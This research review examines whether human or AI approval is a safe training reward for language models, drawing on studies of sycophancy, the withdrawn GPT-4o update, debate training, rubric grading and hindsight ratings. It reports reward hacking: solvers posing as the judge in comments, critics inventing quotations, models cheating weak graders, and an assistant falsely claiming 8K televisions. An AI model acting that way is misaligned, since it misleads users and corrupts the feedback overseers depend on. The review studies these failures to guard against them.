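Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority. However, the model wrote the endorsing and correcting answers under instructions to agree or correct, and answers written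 without those instructions might score differently.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy: subtracting a penalty from the reward of each agreeing answer. They did not test it, and a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, though the model might learn to evade detection. They suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person often shares the mistake. They did not test this either, but it fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement with mistaken moral and interpersonal claims more than the crowd workers did.

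### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy. The update's training reward came partly from users' ratings of replies to their own messages. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

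The checks before release shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI compared the old and new versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now also part of the reward. A model that gets better at earning thumbs-up will do well on that comparison whether its replies are more useful or merely more flattering. OpenAI's other tests covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems of this kind as reasons to delay a release.

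This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, and Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has had such effects in practice. But the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, so it was not a controlled experiment. The case also provides little evidence about training on the judgments of paid annotators, who have no personal stake in the answer. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate, so the size of any change in factual accuracy is unknown.

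### Adding a critic during training

If training makes a model better at fooling its judge, training a second model to expose the first one's mistakes might keep the judge reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the judgments), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct.

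In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short case against the solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solver. The same model played both parts and trained on both. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a third version.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
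|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Its larger benefit came later in training, when having a critic kept accuracy near its peak. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. This matters most in subjects with no answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

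Some of the solver's tricks were crude. Without a critic, it began adding comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or another reviewer. About 90% of solutions had these comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A human rater would probably notice such comments, so this part of the problem may not carry over to human approval.

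The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Even critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because their reward depended on the solver losing. With a weakened judge, critics made up quotations and claimed errors that weren't there. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped with the weakened judge but not with the standard one.

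Some of the stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers lowered the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Both changes could delay or prevent exploitation of the judge, but they don't obviously explain why the peak was higher. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

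Nobody has run this kind of experiment on medical, legal or historical questions. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely plausible one when a question has no definite answer. Even in mathematics, they had difficulty training a truthful critic. When they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict on both correct and incorrect solutions, it improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognize correct solutions itself.

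## Where approval-based training is safe

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on people's approval of its medical, legal or historical answers and then measured how many of its errors they accept. Developers have to extrapolate to these subjects from tests of raters on ordinary answers and from training experiments in mathematics, code and reading.

### The evidence by domain

The table gives the best available figure for each kind of question. "Empty" means nobody seems to have measured how often these raters approve wrong answers to that kind of question.

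| Type of question | Who rates | What they can check | Best figure for the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a definite answer | LMArena visitors | The calculation | Chose the correct answer over a wrong one 74% of the time (Jung and colleagues) | Moderate: about 490 prompts, labeled by models |
| Mathematical proofs | Trained graders | Each step, by reading | Empty | None on the gap; graders agree about 90% of the time |
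| Programs | Students who know Python | The program's behavior on their own tests | Approved 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after (Wen and colleagues) | Moderate: ten raters and a small model |
| Medical advice | Lay readers | Little without a reference work | Called 87% of low-accuracy answers valid, and 95% of high-accuracy ones (Shekar and colleagues) | Moderate: an old model, and some "low-accuracy" answers were only doubtful |
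| Medical advice | Physicians | The answer against their training and guidelines | Empty | None on the gap; two physicians agree 84% of the time |
| Legal advice | Lay readers | The cited law, if they can interpret it | Empty | None |
| Financial advice | Lay users | Whether the advice fits their stated needs | Empty | Weak: better and worse advisers got similar ratings |
| Claims about COVID-19 | Lay judges | Cited sources | Sided with a lone adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (Rahman and colleagues) | Moderate: 448 sessions on one subject |
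| Historical explanation | Lay readers | Dates and quotations, but not the weight of each cause | Empty | None |
| Political judgment | Lay readers | Factual claims only | Empty | None on approval, though much on persuasion |

Six of the ten cells for the gap are empty. The other figures come from experiments that differed in their raters, time limits and difficulty, so they can't support a firm ranking. Three of the experiments allow rough estimates of discrimination (d′) of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.7 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for medical advice. That is the order one would expect from how easily these raters can check an answer, but with only three experiments it could be a coincidence.

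### A test for using approval as reward

Raters must reject even the most convincing wrong answers, because training favors whichever answers earn the highest reward. Under the formula for the optimal model, training multiplies the odds of a particular wrong answer against a correct one by

exp((approval of the wrong answer − approval of the correct answer) / β)

This factor is above 1 whenever raters approve the wrong answer more often than the correct one, so the average false-positive rate can be misleading. In the earlier three-answer example, where raters approved 90% of the persuasive errors, training with β at 0.05 increased these errors from 5% to 42% of answers. If raters approved only 60% of them, the average false-positive rate before training would be only slightly lower, at 24% instead of 27%, but training would reduce persuasive errors to under 0.2% of answers.

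Raters must also keep rejecting these answers as training proceeds, since a test beforehand can miss errors that training later makes common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an error that raters approve 90% of the time, and nearly all the other wrong answers are plainly wrong. A test of 500 answers would miss the persuasive error about 95% of the time. Yet under the formula, with β at 0.01, answers with that error would make up about 80% of the model's output. The error might never come up in real training, but a developer can't count on that. It is safer to test raters repeatedly on new answers from the current model, especially the wrong answers with the highest reward.

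Finally, the remaining mistakes must not be too harmful. If training makes 20 more answers in every thousand correct and two more persuasively wrong, it does more good than harm only if each such error does less than ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true for film recommendations but not for drug doses. Errors also do less harm when users notice them in time to correct them.

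These conditions apply only where approval stands in for correctness, and not to matters of tone or taste.

### Three cases

Approval is a reasonable reward for most software if the rater approves code only when it passes a thorough set of tests, and the model can't read or change those tests during training. Otherwise the model may write code that works only on the tests. The main remaining risk is a fault that the tests don't reach. For example, if a fault in a function that sorts customer records affects 5% of inputs, 34 random tests will miss it about 17% of the time, and 100 will miss it about 0.6% of the time. Random inputs rarely include oddities such as an empty list, so a good tester adds those deliberately. A missed fault in most software is usually a nuisance that someone can fix, but this level of testing would not be enough for the software in a pacemaker. The argument also doesn't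 cover a rater who only reads the code.

Lay readers' approval is a poor measure of whether medical advice is accurate, even before a model is trained on it. In Shekar and colleagues' study, readers approved 87% of low-accuracy answers on average, and the most convincing of these could easily have matched the 95% average for accurate answers. Nobody has measured how these approval rates would change during training, but in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment the false-positive rate rose by about 24 points. Some medical errors are also dangerous, and patients may never discover them. Lay readers can still report whether they understood the advice.

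The problem is different for essays on the causes of the First World War. Historians disagree about how much the alliance system mattered compared with decisions made in Berlin or Vienna, so nobody can count how many wrong essays raters approve. A developer can't show that the first condition holds, however careful the raters are.

Raters may not have a settled preference to report on questions of blame and value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of research in which people gave survey answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They argue that a rating is valid when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and answer a question that doesn't distort those views. In ratings of how harmful content was, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed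 the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could check essay ratings for this inconsistency by showing raters the same pair of essays again weeks later, or in the opposite order. Some inconsistency is tolerable, since someone who picks the same essay three times out of four still has a weak preference. But even perfectly stable ratings would not show that the preferred essay is correct.

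### Automatic checks and rubrics

When a program can check whether an answer is correct, a developer can base the reward on that check instead of a rater's judgment. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, but they do so only if they are strict enough. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe training a model on the same programming tasks with a weak grader and with a strict one. The model learned to cheat only with the weak grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares the reward that models received with whether they had solved the problem. When models began to cheat, true performance stopped improving in two of them and fell in two others. The models also cheated on programming tasks outside their training, though less often on harder ones.

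For open questions, a rubric can bring expert knowledge into the reward without an expert reading every answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three leading models as the reference. At intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel models marked as unmet. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, while with the stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

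A stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the panel judged medical answers by the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the same models' answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to whether its claims were true or whether it left out unwanted material. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include, but they can't foresee every false statement a model might add.

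Models wrote those rubrics, so training on expert-written rubrics might work better. The panel showed a similar split on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, but the model had not been trained on those criteria. HealthBench gives only 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, though this is more than the generated rubrics give. The panel was also made up of models, which may miss the same problems as the graders.

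Two papers propose ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using a program to grade every criterion that a program can check, and showing the grading model only the material it needs for the rest. Neither method helps with errors that no criterion covers.

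### Ratings after the outcome is known

Another substitute is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the buyer had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the buyer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the buyer rated it only after deciding what to buy and learning whether it met their requirement. A language model played the buyer throughout training and simulated the outcomes.

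Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. They scored each choice as −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
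| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either. Yet people who used the ordinary assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The false claim pleases buyers only until they find out how the purchase turned out.

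The method depends on having outcomes that reveal the error. The simulation had access to a television's true features, such as whether it has 8K resolution, but a simulated patient's recovery would depend on the simulating model's medical knowledge. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant gains nothing by distorting its advice if the simulation's errors don't depend on what it said. Even then, it would learn to give advice that suits a mistaken simulation. Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they come late, and a patient may recover despite bad advice. An essay about 1914 has no later outcome that could reveal its errors.

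### Approval limited to style and usefulness

A developer can also apply approval-based rewards to only part of a model's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek added preference-based training to its R1 model, the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. This gives readers less protection than it gives the reasoning, because a false summary can still look useful.

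Training a model's style can also change how often it is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on real chatbot replies that had been rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11.9 points more often when the user expressed sadness. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the replies did about as well as before or better, so the training process alone did not cause the extra errors.

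These models were trained to imitate warm replies, not trained on approval, so the size of the effect may differ. But the result suggests that comparing only equally correct answers would not fully protect accuracy, because the warm replies were also meant to keep the original content. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so a developer who rewards warmth would need to check accuracy in conversations where users are upset or state a mistaken belief.

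### Differences within a domain

The domains in the table give only a first guess about whether a check is available, because questions within a domain can differ widely. Checking a dose against a label is easier than weighing five symptoms, though both are medicine, and a long proof is harder to judge than a multiplication. The test therefore applies to a particular kind of question, rater and time limit, rather than to a whole domain.

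Finer categories need far more data, though. To estimate a false-positive rate of about 30% to within 5 points, a developer needs verdicts on roughly 320 wrong answers. Jung and colleagues sorted LMArena's prompts into 8 broad subjects and 400 narrow topics. Measuring the rate that precisely in every category would take about 2,600 verdicts for the subjects and 129,000 for the topics. It may be more practical to sort questions by how they can be checked rather than by subject, and to measure separately only those where errors would do serious harm.

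### Habits that spread between domains

A more serious objection is that one model answers every kind of question, so a habit it learns in one domain may appear in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on finance, security and sports. They found that rates in the two domains roughly followed

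z(rate in the new domain) = a + b × z(rate in the training domain)

where z is the same transformation used to calculate d′. For sycophancy, the line was close to equality, so a model that flattered users in half of its legal answers would do so in about half of its financial ones. Unsafe advice spread less completely, and updating only the last few layers of the network reduced its spread further. Updating only those layers made no such difference for sycophancy.

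Mukherjee and colleagues trained by imitation, so their results show that the habit can spread once a model has it, but don't show that approval creates it. Evidence from approval-based training is weaker. After ordinary RLHF on shopping advice alone, Liang and colleagues' model scored 0.700 on a sycophancy test, slightly worse than its earlier 0.685 (lower is better). The RLHS version scored 0.667, slightly better than before. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from the models that produced its preference data, even when the data seem harmless.

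Exploiting a reward in one way can also lead a model to misbehave in others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that gaming code tests and sycophancy encouraged each other in a model trained to look for such exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misaligned behavior increased only in training runs where the model learned to exploit its reward. Telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the increase.

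Other results suggest that the spread is limited. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on sycophantic answers raised broader misalignment by less than 5 percentage points. Approval-based training also may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in several open models and found that the largest increase generally came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

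Even so, passing the test in one domain does not make approval safe for the whole model. A developer who trains on approval of travel advice should also measure errors in medical and legal answers, because leaving those subjects out of the approval data would not by itself keep the answers free of flattery.

### Stronger models

Most of the figures in the table come from old or small models. The first condition depends on the most convincing wrong answer a model can produce, which may well become more convincing as models improve. Better graders and critics could offset this.

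Experiments offer little guidance on how the balance will change. In the Scale AI study, the share of the weaker grader's new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The larger models showed no sign of exploiting the grader more, but all three are small by current standards.

The figures that depend on a reader's judgment are the most likely to go out of date. Better writing doesn't help a faulty program pass its tests, although a stronger model may be better at finding gaps in them. Developers should therefore repeat the measurements for each new model, especially before increasing optimization pressure.

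### Abilities that no program can check

If developers avoided approval-based training altogether and rewarded only what a program can check, models would improve at mathematics and code, but their medical explanations, essays and advice would improve only as a side effect. DeepSeek's V3 report describes using a learned reward model for creative writing because those prompts have no definite right answer. Leaving an ability untrained isn't safe either, since a model that explains a diagnosis badly can mislead a patient.

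Failing the test is a stronger reason to avoid optimizing heavily for approval than to avoid using approval at all. In the three-answer example, light training made the model more accurate even though raters preferred the persuasive errors. It is hard to know when to stop training. In medicine, physicians could periodically grade a small sample of answers, and the developer could end training when accuracy stops rising, even if patients' ratings are still going up.

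The Scale AI researchers tried a signal for rubric training that can be computed without the panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program then calculates how much less likely the model would be to write them without it. This gap shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising to the end or close to it. The researchers could confirm this only because they had the panel's verdicts for comparison. For an essay on the causes of a war, historians could check the facts and flag arguments that the evidence rules out, but a developer would still have no measure of whether the remaining explanations were becoming more accurate or only more persuasive.
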